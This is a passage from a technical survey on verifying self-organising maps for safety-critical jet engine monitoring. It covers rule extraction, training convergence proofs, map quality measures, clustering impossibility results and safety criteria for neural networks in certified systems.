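The flight rules have no agreement figure. Darrah and colleagues found the accuracy of these rules harder to judge than that of the iris rules. They planned to measure how much of the input space the boxes cover and how far their edges lie from the true borders.

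In *Intrusion Detection Based on Rule Extraction from Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks*, Sheikhan and Khalili (2010) reused the algorithm to detect attacks on computer networks. They trained on 49,402 connection records from a standard data set that describes each connection by 41 features. Of the systems they compared, theirs was best at recognising attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights, a type of attack that most methods detect poorly. A conventional neural network using 25 of the features did better on the other three types.

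### Slanted borders, upright boxes

The cells have flat sides, as shown in the previous section, but those sides are usually slanted, so an upright box fits them badly. For example, if a square has both axes running from 0 to 4, with prototype P at (1, 1) and prototype Q at (3, 3), the border between their cells runs diagonally from the top left corner to the bottom right.

Suppose P's training examples reach as far as (0, 3.5) and (3.5, 0), near the two ends of the diagonal. P's box must then span 0 to 3.5 in both directions. If Q's examples reach (0.5, 4) and (4, 0.5), Q's box spans 0.5 to 4 in both directions, and the two boxes overlap across more than half of the square. Even the input (3, 3), which coincides with prototype Q, satisfies both rules, so a program that tried P's rule first would wrongly assign it to P. The input (0.1, 3.7) satisfies neither rule, although it lies in P's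 cell. If the border were vertical, the boxes would fit well, with only a thin gap between the nearest examples on either side.

Both faults occur in published rules. An aircraft at Mach 0.7739 and 20,268 feet, with its nose at 2.145 degrees, falls between the first two of the three printed F-15 rules and satisfies none of them. *Rule Extraction and Insertion to Improve the Performance of a Dynamic Cell Structure* (Elsarrar, 2019) lists six rules from a later iris network. The first and third overlap in all four measurements, though both name the same species. Elsarrar expects less overlap with more variables, which is reasonable because two rules overlap only if their ranges overlap in every variable.

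### Exact rules and their cost

A later geometric algorithm captures the cells exactly. According to Elsarrar, its rules agree with the network 100 per cent of the time but are hard to understand.

A map with 100 prototypes and eight readings has 4,950 pairs of prototypes. The border between each pair is an inequality containing nine numbers, so an exact description of the cells needs about 45,000 numbers, compared with 800 in the prototypes themselves. An engineer can discard the borders between cells that don't touch, but each remaining inequality is still hard to read because it combines temperature, pressure and vibration in one sum with long decimals.

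*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* describes the mismatch between a network and rules extracted after training as irreducible. For a map, this is true only if the rules have to be simple. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because exact rules restate the geometry that the network already uses. Any lower score would point to a programming error. Exact rules are more useful to software than to readers. Elsarrar notes that they can run in place of a frozen network and help refine the readable rules. Darrah and colleagues suggest giving extracted rules to a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible states for violations of a requirement.

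Another way to get readable cells is to make the clusters themselves box-shaped. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) asked how much looser the clusters must become if a tree of yes-or-no questions, each about one variable, has to define them. For k-medians, which minimises the total distance from the data to the cluster centres, *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proves that with k clusters the total need never grow by more than a factor of

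1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

With 100 clusters, that is about 6.2. For k-means, which uses squared distances and is closer to a self-organising map, *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) constructs data for which the loss grows much faster, at least in proportion to k/log k. These are worst cases, and the loss on engine data may be smaller.

Slanted borders can still be readable. In the sketch above, a point is in P's cell exactly when its two readings add up to no more than 4, which is easier to read than P's box. *Interpretable Clustering via Multi-Polytope Machines* (2021) looks for borders of this kind, with few variables and small whole-number coefficients. However, *Cluster Explanation via Polyhedral Descriptions* (2022) points out that these limits can make an error-free description impossible even when the clusters don't overlap, and proves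 that finding the simplest one is NP-hard.

### Comparing the rules with the specification

Darrah and colleagues compared the F-15 rules with the project's requirements specification and interface document. The most direct check compares each rule's input and output ranges with those the documents allow. They expected this check to expose badly initialised cells, such as the all-zero ones described earlier.

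This check is weaker than it looks because the algorithm takes each input range from recorded inputs, so a box can extend outside the flight envelope only if some of those inputs did. A prototype that stays at zero and never matches an input gets no rule, and the reviewer has to notice that the rule is missing. The outer cells also accept inputs far beyond the training data, and no box describes those inputs. The check is more useful when the F-15 system simulates a failure, because the network may then learn from inputs outside the expected ranges. Darrah and colleagues propose using the rules to find such regions and simulate them further.

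They also wanted to check for smooth change between regions of the flight envelope, which a research project may need even if it isn't a written requirement. In the three printed rules, one output ranges from −0.0026 to 0.0030, then from 0.0032 to 0.0080, then from 0.0080 to 0.0167. The ranges almost join up, as they would if the output changed smoothly. But they don't show where in each box a value occurs, so the output could still jump at a border.

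The rules also need checking. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) asks whether a set of rules holds for the network, whether the rules contradict one another, and whether they determine the output for every input. Most of these problems are co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, so solving them can also take exponential time in the worst case.

Box rules for a frozen map are easier to check. A linear programme can search each box for an input that belongs to a cell with a different label. For P's box in the sketch, it could return (3, 3). A short program can find contradictions by comparing the ranges of each pair of boxes. Proving that the boxes leave no gaps is still hard when there are many variables.

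If a network learns in service, the rules extracted from it describe it only as it was at the time of extraction. Darrah and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction to follow the changes. *Rule Extraction to Understand Changes in an Adaptive System*, a 2011 chapter by Darrah and Taylor, set out to turn the technique into a practical tool that could also monitor a network's state.

### Starting from an expert's rules

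Elsarrar, Darrah's doctoral student, also used rules to initialise the network. An expert writes rules before training, and the centre of each rule's box becomes a starting prototype, labelled with the rule's output. Training then adjusts these prototypes, and the expert can inspect the rules extracted afterwards. Without the expert's rules, the network starts from two random prototypes.

Only the centre of each box enters the network, so the network doesn't preserve the expert's limits. In a test on US counties, the expert's rules for high mortality required 17.7 to 38 per cent of adults to be uninsured, and those for average mortality required 10.9 to 17.7 per cent. The centres are 27.85 and 14.3 per cent, so on this variable alone the network's border is midway between them, at about 21.1 per cent instead of 17.7. A county with 19 per cent uninsured meets the expert's condition for high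 mortality but is initially nearer to the prototype for average mortality.

Elsarrar first tested rule insertion on the iris data, with ten training runs for each starting method. The network's average accuracy rose from 92.4 to 94.7 per cent, and that of its extracted rules from 90.2 to 94.2. Each run tested about 37 flowers, so the network classified, on average, less than one more flower correctly per run. Elsarrar inserted rules similar to ones extracted from earlier networks, not rules supplied by a botanist, so the network started with information already drawn from the iris data.

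The county test did involve an expert, Cossman, a researcher who had studied the data. The network had to classify mortality in 3,058 counties as high, average or low, using 12 variables grouped as social, economic and access to services. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last two columns are for the networks with inserted rules, and agreement covers only the counties that both the network and the rules could classify.

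| Variables | Network correct, no rules inserted (%) | Network correct, rules inserted (%) | Agreement with extracted rules (%) | Counties both classified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 100 | 89.6 |
| Economic and social | 67.2 | 71.0 | 100 | 92.6 |
| Economic and access | 63.6 | 70.8 | 100 | 93.8 |
| Social and access | 78.6 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 11.0 |
| Economic | 67.4 | 69.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
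| Social | 67.2 | 67.8 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Access | 73.0 | 72.0 | 98.4 | 64.8 |

Six of the seven networks improved, by up to about seven percentage points. The expert's knowledge may not fully explain the gains, because almost any sensible starting positions might beat two random points. A comparison with prototypes placed on randomly chosen counties would have helped to show how much the expert's knowledge contributed.

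### Agreement is not accuracy

In five rows of the table, the rules match the network on every county that both could classify, yet the network is wrong about roughly three counties in ten. In an earlier run with 20 variables, agreement was 100 per cent and accuracy was about 60 per cent. The rules had reproduced the network's mistakes. Likewise, if a map labels a damaged engine "healthy", a perfectly faithful rule will too.

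An agreement figure also means little without the share of cases it covers. In one early run on the four access variables, the extracted rules were right every time, but the rules and the network could both classify only 0.7 per cent of the data.

Wide boxes cover more cases but are less informative. One rule from the 20-variable run predicts low mortality for counties where 23 to 98 per cent of homes are occupied, income per person is between about $24,000 and $64,000, and 18 other conditions hold. The rule is easy to read, but its ranges are so wide that an expert would find it hard to disagree with.

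*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) separates the two checks. It extracts a logical formula, such as "there is someone who is this person's father", from a small network and proves that the two agree on every permitted input. It then checks whether the formula is equivalent to the intended one. The second check needs a complete statement of the right answer, which is rarely available for a sensor check on a jet engine. The requirements might specify what to do when two sensors differ by five per cent, but for most other combinations of readings, a reviewer can only test the rules on engines whose condition is already known.

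## Training a map and judging whether its clusters are right

The proofs and rules described so far start from a finished map. They can't show why training produced that map rather than another, or that its groups match real differences between engines. If an engineer repeats the training from different starting values, the new map may group the same flights differently without invalidating any proof about the old one.

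### What mathematicians have proved about training

Mathematicians have nearly complete results only for maps whose input is a single reading, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and whose prototypes are arranged in a row. Such a map is ordered if the prototype values only rise, or only fall, along the row.

Once a row of prototypes is in order, updates keep it in order. Each update shrinks the gap between a prototype and the example to a fraction 1 − α·h of its previous size. That fraction is smallest for the best-matching unit and larger for prototypes further from it along the row, so no prototype can pass its neighbour. For instance, if the example is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5, and h is 1 for the best-matching unit and 0.61 for its neighbours, prototypes at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 move to 0.29, 0.45 and 0.78.

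Proving that a disordered row ever becomes ordered is harder. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (Cottrell, Fort and Pagès, 2007) surveys the results up to 1997. The first complete proof, by Cottrell and Fort in 1987, assumed evenly spread inputs and a neighbourhood one step wide. *Self-organizing maps* (Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten, 1992) extended the ordering part of the proof to any neighbourhood function that falls steadily with distance on the grid. It showed that from any starting position, some finite sequence of examples puts the row in order, and that random draws will eventually produce such a sequence. The proof sets no limit on how many draws this takes, and Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten admit that it gives little insight into how the algorithm creates order.

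Once the row is ordered, its prototypes settle on a single final position if the learning rate shrinks so that the rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number, as with α = 1/t. The theorem also needs the logarithm of the input density to be concave, which rules out any density with two separate peaks, such as that of fuel flow in an engine that spends most of its life either idling or cruising. The theorem therefore does not cover data with distinct clusters, which are the usual reason for training a map.

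The ordering and settling proofs don't combine into a single proof either, because the first keeps the learning rate constant and the second needs it to shrink. Cottrell and colleagues knew of no proof that a shrinking rate is certain to order the row. Both proofs also assume that the neighbourhood never changes, whereas practical training narrows it. *Cognitive Modelling Aspects of Neurodevelopmental Disorders Using Standard and Oscillating Neighbourhood SOM* (2025) found that maps form reasonably well with a constant learning rate, but that a shrinking neighbourhood is essential. The proofs also describe endless training, while real runs stop. *parHSOM* (2026), which speeds up layered maps by running them in parallel, describes the usual practice of training until the map meets criteria that the researcher has set.

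Very little is certain when each example has more than one reading. Nobody has found a set of ordered states that the map can't leave. Erwin and colleagues show why with four prototypes at the corners of a square. Suppose the examples keep arriving near the centre, always slightly closer to one corner. The two prototypes next to that corner on the grid move inwards faster than the one opposite it. Eventually these two are closer to each other than to the opposite prototype, although they are further from each other on the grid. A long run of such examples is unlikely but possible.

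The survey has no proof even for the most obvious case, where two readings are evenly spread over a square and the map is a square grid. In simulations, the grid unfolds and stays unfolded. Cottrell and colleagues could check numerically that this state is stable, but they could not prove it. A 10-by-10 map of eight engine readings is much more complex than this case.

### The missing error function

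Training a typical neural network means reducing an error function step by step. This function gives a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, which developers can use to compare two runs or notice that one has got stuck. Erwin and colleagues proved that Kohonen's original training rule has no such function when the inputs come from a continuous range.

Their argument concerns the average push an update gives each prototype. If all the pushes were slopes of one surface, they would have to be symmetric: moving prototype 1 slightly would change the push on prototype 2 by as much as moving prototype 2 would change the push on prototype 1. This symmetry fails even for a row of prototypes with one evenly spread reading. Erwin and colleagues could construct a separate function for each prototype, but not one shared by all of them.

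Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, traced the failure to a mismatch. The original rule picks the best-matching unit by plain distance, then moves its neighbours as well, so the natural error to reduce is the squared distance to all of them, weighted by neighbourhood. Take three prototypes in a row with the values 0, 2 and 10. Let each end prototype give weight 2/3 to itself and 1/3 to its neighbour, while the middle one gives 1/2 to itself and 1/4 to each side. An example at 1 is equally close to the first two prototypes. Its weighted error is

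- 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 = 1 if the first prototype wins
- 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 81 = 21 if the second one does.

The error jumps from 1 to 21 when an example drifts across this border. Each update also moves the borders, and the original rule does not account for the resulting jumps.

Heskes and Kappen's repair is to pick the winner by the weighted error itself:

b = the value of i that makes Σ_j h(i,j)·‖x − w_j‖² smallest

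The sum runs over all prototypes j. In the example, the border moves from 1 to about 4.5, where the two errors are equal, so crossing it causes no jump. The rest of the update stays the same, and training now takes random steps that, on average, lead downhill on a known function.

The function can still have several low points. Heskes and Kappen calculated them for three prototypes and one evenly spread reading. When the interaction between neighbours was weaker than about 0.08 on their scale, the function had six low points: the two ordered rows and four rows with a kink. When the interaction was stronger, only the ordered rows remained. This supports the usual advice to start with a wide neighbourhood and narrow it later.

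The repaired rule needs extra arithmetic. A map with 100 prototypes and eight readings needs 800 multiplications to find the distances to one example. If each neighbourhood holds nine prototypes, the weighted sums add another 900. A modern computer can do this quickly. The proofs about the frozen map can still hold if every prototype's neighbourhood weights add up to the same total, because the term ‖x‖² then cancels and the borders stay flat. According to *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020), the original rule closely approximates the repaired one, and the two coincide when the radius is small, as it usually is late in training.

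Training data are always finite, which softens the negative result a little. Cottrell and colleagues explain that, for a finite set of examples and a fixed neighbourhood, the original rule goes downhill locally on a weighted error like the one above. But that function has breaks wherever an example lies on a border between cells, and nobody had analysed it completely. It also changes each time the radius shrinks.

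### Measuring a finished map

If theory can't vouch for the training, a developer can at least measure the result. Forest, Azzag and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey and Implementation of Performance Metrics for Self-Organized Maps*, collected more than a dozen measures and published code for them. Two of the four authors worked at the engine maker Safran. Quantisation error is the average distance from an example to its best-matching unit:

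QE = (1/N) · Σ ‖x − w_b‖

where N is the number of examples and the sum runs over all of them. Topographic error measures the order of the grid:

TE = (number of examples whose two closest prototypes are not neighbours on the grid) / N

Suppose a row of four prototypes bends into a U, with positions (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2). The first and last are at opposite ends of the row but close together in the data.

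| Example | Closest prototype | Distance | Second closest | Neighbours in the row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0) | 1 | 0.3 | 2 | yes |
| (0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | no |
| (2, 1.4) | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | yes |
| (1.5, 2) | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | yes |

The quantisation error is 2.2 / 4 = 0.55 and the topographic error is 1/4. A third measure, combined error, is the distance from an example to its closest prototype plus the length of the path along the grid from there to the second closest. It is 6.8 for the second example, whose path goes round the whole U, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for the others.

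A fault classifier that only looks up the nearest label doesn't use the grid, so a high topographic error needn't harm it. The error matters more if an engineer reads the map on a screen, or if the software blends the outputs of grid neighbours.

Quantisation error has a different weakness for safety work. It is an average, so it can hide a poor fit to rare faults. Suppose 9,990 healthy records lie 0.1 from their prototypes and ten records of a rare fault lie 3.0 from theirs. The quantisation error is 0.103. If the fault records fitted as well as the rest, it would be 0.100, and few reviewers would notice the difference. Reporting the largest distances for each known condition as well as the average helps reveal the poor fit.

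### Starting values, data order and map size

*Initialization of Self-Organizing Maps* (2012) measured how much the starting values matter, using artificial data in simple shapes. The table shows the percentage of the data's variance that the trained prototypes failed to capture, so lower is better. The last column is for a non-random start, which places the prototypes along the main directions in which the data vary.

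| Data | Prototypes | Best random start | Average random start | Worst random start | Start along main directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S shape with scatter | 10 | 13.03 | 13.04 | 13.05 | 13.03 |
| Spiral | 20 | 1.98 | 3.31 | 6.25 | 3.26 |
| Horseshoe | 20 | 1.81 | 3.55 | 7.23 | 5.99 |
| Horseshoe | 50 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.32 |
| Tree | 100 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

With 10 prototypes on the S shape, the prototypes' starting positions made no practical difference. With 20 on the horseshoe, the worst start left four times as much variance uncaptured as the best. The non-random start gives the same map every time, which is useful for an audit, but with 50 prototypes on the horseshoe it did worse than the worst random start.

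The order of the data affects the result of the stepwise rule. Suppose a prototype starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.5. If the examples arrive as 1 and then 0, it moves to 0.5 and ends at 0.25. If they arrive as 0 and then 1, it ends at 0.5. A shrinking learning rate reduces this effect late in training but does not remove it, so it is bad to train on a log file in date order, with all the winter flights first. The batch version uses all the examples at once, so their order has no effect apart from rounding.

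Map size is harder to choose because a larger map can nearly always fit its training data more closely. With one prototype per example, the quantisation error can fall to zero, but the map has only memorised the data. Choosing the size therefore requires another criterion, such as how well the result holds up on a fresh sample of data.

### Telling stable neighbours from accidental ones

Collecting new samples from failing engines is expensive, so statisticians simulate them. In *Statistical tools to assess the reliability of self-organizing maps*, De Bodt, Cottrell and Verleysen did this with the bootstrap, which draws new data sets from the existing one.

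1. From a file of n examples, draw n at random, putting each one back after drawing it. Some examples appear several times and others not at all.
2. Train a map on this resample, always from the same starting values.
3. For a chosen pair of examples, record whether they land within r grid steps of each other.
4. Repeat this for 100 resamples and compute the share in which the pair were neighbours. Only resamples that contain both examples count, which is about 40 in 100.
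5. Compare that share with chance. On a 7-by-7 grid, a prototype and its immediate neighbours make up nine of the 49 places, so two unrelated examples would land within one step of each other about 18 per cent of the time.

With 40 usable resamples, shares above roughly 0.3 or below roughly 0.06 are unlikely to be due to chance at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Between those limits, two examples being neighbours on one particular map is not reliable evidence about them.

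De Bodt and colleagues tried this on seven economic and social figures, such as population growth, inflation and income per head, for 96 countries in 1996. The table gives some of the shares. An asterisk marks those that differ significantly from chance.

| Pair | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Finland and Ireland | 0.92* | 1.00* |
| Greece and Italy | 0.58* | 0.87* |
| South Korea and Israel | 0.31 | 0.72* |
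| Albania and Ivory Coast | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Namibia and Uruguay | 0.00* | 0.15* |

Maps trained on different resamples consistently place Finland and Ireland together and Namibia and Uruguay apart. If a single map showed Albania next to Ivory Coast, an analyst would do well to ignore that placement. When countries within one step of each other on the map counted as neighbours, 82.4 per cent of all pairs gave a significant result.

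When de Bodt and colleagues tested whether pairs of countries shared a prototype, only 4.7 per cent of pairs were significant, about what chance would produce. This is unsurprising, because with 96 countries and 49 prototypes each cell holds only about two countries on average. But a fault classifier relies on this same relation, because its label for an example depends on the cell. A developer who wants dependable cells needs far more examples than prototypes.

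More data do not guarantee stability, though. The second real data set had eight measurements for each of more than 4,000 abalone shells. On a 6-by-6 map, the shares looked much like those of an unorganised map, and most neighbourhoods were no more stable than chance would produce. De Bodt and colleagues attribute this to the data, which don't fall into separate classes. Engine wear data may well lack separate classes too, since wear usually grows gradually. A map will still divide such data into cells, and the boundaries will look as definite as any others.

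The same resamples also help in choosing the map size. For each size, de Bodt and colleagues computed how much the total squared distance to the best-matching units varied across resamples, as a percentage of its mean. For the countries, this variation rose with map size and jumped between 7 by 7 and 8 by 8, so they chose 7 by 7. On artificial data with three clear clusters, it fell sharply when the number of prototypes went from five to six and from eight to nine, because a multiple of three always divides equally among the clusters, while a spare prototype can end up in a different cluster on each run. The abalone data showed no clear jump, so the method didn't help choose a size there.

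De Bodt and colleagues didn't vary the starting values here because their earlier simulations had found maps "highly insensitive" to them. The horseshoe results above cast doubt on that as a general rule. Their narrower finding, that changes in the sample matter much more than changes in the starting values, may hold for the data they used. Varying both takes little effort for a safety-critical map.

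Resampling uses only the data a developer already has. If every flight in the file comes from one airline in a temperate climate, none of the 100 resamples will include flights through desert dust. The groups may then be stable across all the resamples but wrong for half the fleet.

### Why no method can claim the correct grouping

Forest and colleagues note that clustering generally has no correct answer to compare the groups with, which makes stability more important. Xu and Saleh say the user must instead decide the number of clusters, what counts as similar and how to judge the result. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that even three modest principles for guiding such choices can't all hold together. The theorem covers methods that take the distances between points and return a grouping, and its conditions are as follows.

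- Scale-invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- Consistency: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Four engine records, a, b, c and d, are enough to show why. By richness, there must be some set of distances for which the method puts all four in one group. Suppose it does so when every distance is 1. By consistency, it must then return one group whenever every distance is 1 or less. By richness, there must also be some set of distances for which it returns the two groups {a, b} and {c, d}. Suppose it does so when the distance is 1 within each pair and 10 between the pairs. By consistency, it must then return these two groups whenever the distances within pairs are at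 most 1 and the distances between pairs are at least 10.

If the distances inside each group are 0.1 and the others are 1, every distance is 1 or less, so the method returns one group. Multiplying every distance by ten gives distances of 1 and 10, so the method must return two groups. This contradicts scale-invariance, which requires the same answer in both cases. Richness guarantees that some such numbers exist, and the same argument works for any of them.

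A clustering method can meet any two of the three conditions. Kleinberg shows this with single linkage, which keeps joining the closest groups until a stopping rule applies. Stopping at a fixed number of groups violates only richness, stopping at a fixed distance violates only scale-invariance, and stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates only consistency.

A map with a fixed number of prototypes cannot satisfy richness, but this seems harmless. *Towards Continuous Consistency Axiom* (2022) describes a milder version for such methods, which requires only that they can produce every grouping into exactly k groups. Kleinberg also proved that k-means and its relatives violate consistency, and the way they violate it should worry a safety engineer. Suppose 100 healthy engine records all lie 1 apart, five damaged ones lie 0.1 apart, and each healthy record is 1.1 from each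 damaged one. The method chooses two records as centres to minimise the sum of squared distances from each record to its nearest centre.

| Position of the two centres | Total at first | Total after the healthy records tighten |
|---|---|---|
| One healthy, one damaged | 99.0 | 50.5 |
| Both healthy | 104.1 | 7.0 |

At first the method separates damaged engines from healthy ones. Then the healthy records contract into two tight halves of 50, with distances of 0.1 within each half, perhaps because the airline began to fly two standard routes. The damaged engines haven't changed, but the best choice is now to place one centre in each healthy half, so the five damaged records join a healthy group. This example uses Kleinberg's construction with invented numbers. A self-organising map isn't exactly k-means, but it comes close once its neighbourhood has narrowed.

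In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David reject the common reading that the theorem rules out any general theory of clustering. They trace the problem to consistency, which requires the old grouping to remain the best one when its groups move further apart. If six groups move apart unevenly, they can form three widely separated pairs. Three groups may then describe the data better, even though the six are no worse than before. Ackerman and Ben-David therefore apply the conditions to a score for a grouping instead of to the method that chooses it. Consistency then requires only that such a move never lower the old grouping's score, and other groupings may gain more.

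In this form the three conditions are compatible, and the following score meets all of them. For each point, the distance to the nearest centre is divided by the distance to the second nearest. The score is the average of these ratios, using the centres that make it smallest, and a lower score is better. For the input (1, 1) in the earlier example with prototypes A, B and C, the ratio is 1.41 / 2.24, or 0.63.

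The reply is convincing but incomplete. It gives developers a principled way to compare groupings, but many scores meet the conditions, and they can rank the same groupings differently. In the engine example, a score could rightly rank the two healthy halves as the better grouping, so someone still has to decide that the groups are meant to identify damage.

Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, avoid the conflict by returning a tree of nested groups. When new sub-groups appear inside a group, the tree can keep both the group and its sub-groups. They prove that infinitely many methods meet tree versions of all three conditions, including a form of single linkage, while several other popular linkage methods fail. The methods that pass can differ widely, but any finite number of them agree on clusters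 that are sufficiently well separated. As with the countries and shells, the choice of method matters most where the data have no clear gaps. A fuel controller needs a single set of clusters, so an engineer would still have to choose the level at which to cut the tree.

### Evidence that can stand in for a correct answer

Paven's master's thesis at Aston University, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), drafted guidelines for assessing neural networks. The project was carried out with Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment. The thesis leaves out unsupervised networks, including Kohonen's. Its summary lists them among techniques with "notoriously difficult problems" that the project had no time to solve, and a later chapter adds that Lloyd's Register's business rarely used them. But Paven insists that the thesis's advice on data applies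 to every kind of model that learns from data.

The most direct substitute is to label the clusters afterwards. Workshop inspections reveal the true condition of some engines, and a developer can check whether each cluster holds mainly one condition. The usual score is purity:

purity = (1/N) · Σ (size of the largest class in each cluster)

Forest and colleagues warn that high purity is easy to reach with small clusters, and is always 1 when every example has its own cluster. Purity also treats all mistakes alike. If 990 healthy and 10 damaged engines share one cluster, its purity is 0.99, but the map misses every damaged engine. A table of missed faults and false alarms for each condition, based on engines not used in training or labelling, is much more informative.

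Another substitute is to write requirements about the consequences of a grouping. For example, a customer can require that the map flag at least 95% of engines in which a later inspection finds a cracked bearing, with no more than one false alarm in 1,000 flights. This is useful because nobody can say whether bearing wear should form one cluster or three. For the sensor check in the fuel computer, the customer might require the estimated temperature to stay within 15 degrees of the true one. A developer can test both requirements, and two quite different maps could pass.

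Such tests apply only to the conditions they include, so the data have to cover the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the component is approved to work. A developer might divide this domain into five altitude bands, four ranges of air temperature and three stages of engine age, and count the flights in each of the 60 combinations. If a combination is empty, the developer needs more data, a narrower approval or an argument that the combination can't occur. The total number of flights is misleading here, because even a million flights can include very few with old engines at hot, high airports. The map will place few prototypes in those conditions because the training data include few examples of them.

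Training examples should also be counted in each cell, because in service a label from a cell with three examples carries the same confidence as one from a cell with 5,000. Dividing the domain finely enough to catch every interaction is as impractical as testing every combination of readings, so someone who knows which conditions change how an engine behaves needs to choose the bands.

Metamorphic testing can find mistakes in a training program without the tester knowing the correct answer. The tester changes the input in a way whose effect is known in advance, trains again and compares the two results. Suppose a program should place a prototype at the average of 1, 2 and 3, but a mistake makes it skip the last example, so it returns 1.5. If the tester reorders the data to 3, 1, 2, it returns 2. The order shouldn't affect the average, so the tester can tell that at least one result is wrong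 without calculating the average.

Kleinberg's conditions and the arithmetic of the update suggest several such tests. The table assumes that every run starts from the same prototypes, changed in the same way as the data where necessary.

| Change to the training data | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the examples | Same map in the batch version; the stepwise version may differ |
| Include every example twice | Same map in the batch version |
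| List the readings in a different order | Same groups |
| Double every reading | Same groups, with every prototype value doubled |
| Record one reading in other units | Same groups only if the program rescales the readings first |
| Pull each group tighter | The groups may change even if the program is correct |

Doubling is a particularly sharp test because computers double binary numbers exactly, so rounding can't explain a difference in the results. K-means fails the consistency test in the last row by design, so a tester who relied on that test could spend weeks looking for a fault in a correct program. Ties cause similar trouble. Kuroda and colleagues prove that a method that always splits its groups in two can't be independent of how the points are numbered, because it has to break ties between equally distant points somehow.

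Metamorphic tests find programming mistakes, and they are quick enough to run after every change to the code. They are a poor check on the quality of the groups, because a program that put every engine in a single group would pass every test in the table.

### Inspecting the map instead of the algorithm

These problems make the training algorithm an unattractive target for certification. A developer would have to show that it reliably finds good groups, but nobody has proved that it converges for realistic maps, and what counts as a good group depends on the application. The frozen map is much easier to certify. Once its 800 numbers, scaling and labels are fixed, the developer can prove which outputs are possible for a region of inputs, count the faults the map misses and measure how far a sensor may drift before the label changes. These results hold regardless of how the numbers were produced.

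Engineers cannot predict every flaw in a trained map, just as they cannot predict every flaw in a cast turbine blade. A blade manufacturer therefore controls the process and inspects each blade. For a map, controlling the process means recording the data file, the order of its examples, the starting values, the radius schedule and the program version. Another engineer can use these records to repeat the run and get the same numbers, or to find out after an incident which examples shaped the cell that gave the wrong label.

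The data need the same care as the map, because inspecting the prototypes can't reveal what is missing from the data. If the file contains no desert flights, for example, nobody can tell that from the 800 numbers. If the developer later adds those flights and retrains, the old inspection doesn't apply to the new map.

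## A fuzzy self-organising map limited by safety constraints

A frozen map fits an engine less well as the engine wears. Retraining restores the fit but requires a new inspection. Between 2003 and 2007, Kurd, Kelly and Austin at the University of York worked on an alternative, a map that keeps learning in service but only within limits that engineers have analysed beforehand. Their work is the most direct attempt to make a self-organising map certifiable.

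*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019), a review of the field, describes two ways to use a neural network where its errors could do harm. Engineers can keep it out of the safety-critical path, or they can make it dependable enough to be part of that path. In the early 2000s, engineers mostly limited networks to giving advice, but the York researchers wanted to use them in the safety-critical path.

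One reason nobody had managed this before, according to Morgan and Austin's *Safety critical neural networks* (1995), was the lack of a specification method that was "not open to misinterpretation". The later York papers put more weight on the lack of analysis. Developers could show that a network did well on test data, but not what it would do on other inputs. Some combined several networks trained in different ways, which gave very low error rates but left each network a black box.

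### Four safety criteria

*Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks* (Kurd and Kelly, 2003) set four requirements for the behaviour of any neural network in a safety-critical role. *Developing artificial neural networks for safety critical systems* (Kurd, Kelly and Austin, 2007) refined them and matched each to faults (defects in the network or its input) and failure modes (the effects an observer would see).

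| Criterion | Faults | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| The network maps inputs to outputs correctly | Wrong parameter values; unsuitable structure; units that respond when they shouldn't, or fail to; missing or misplaced connections | A valid input gives an unwanted and possibly hazardous output; the output jumps during a series of inputs |
| Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable during learning | Learning makes a safe output hazardous; added units exceed the memory; responses become too slow; the method can't learn the examples | An input that used to give a safe output now gives a hazardous one; memory overflows; an answer or the training itself takes too long |
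| It tolerates faulty inputs | An input lies outside the valid area | The output is missing or outside the safe region |
| It produces no hazardous outputs | Any fault in the network, whatever the input | The output is missing or outside the safe region |

The 2003 paper required a "correct" mapping and the 2007 paper a "safe" one. Both papers let a network cover only part of the intended function, provided analysts have found and dealt with the hazards in that part. For example, a sensor check might estimate the temperature only in steady cruise and give no estimate during a climb. This is sensible because developers mostly turn to learning when they can't write a complete specification. But another part of the system must then recognise when the aircraft is climbing.

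A frozen map meets the criterion on learning almost automatically because nothing in it changes. The criterion matters for online learning, where adapting to new conditions can damage what the map learned earlier. For example, a map that adjusts to a worn engine in hot weather should still give safe outputs when the weather turns cold.

In their criterion on faulty inputs, Kurd and Kelly define a faulty input as one outside a specified set. This includes a temperature reading of 5,000 degrees but not a plausible reading of 600 degrees from a stuck sensor. They suggest that the network should either detect and suppress faulty inputs or keep its output and weights in a safe state when it receives them. They make this criterion optional because some applications can guarantee good inputs by other means.

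Kurd and Kelly accept methods that treat the network as a black box for the last criterion, such as a limit on the output or a separate monitor. A fixed limit is easy to check but crude, because a fuel flow that is right for take-off could be dangerous at idle.

### Arguments about the product

A process argument for a component's safety is based on how people built it, for instance that they held reviews, followed a coding standard and kept records. A product argument uses evidence about the finished component's behaviour, such as a proof that it can never open the fuel valve beyond 32 per cent.

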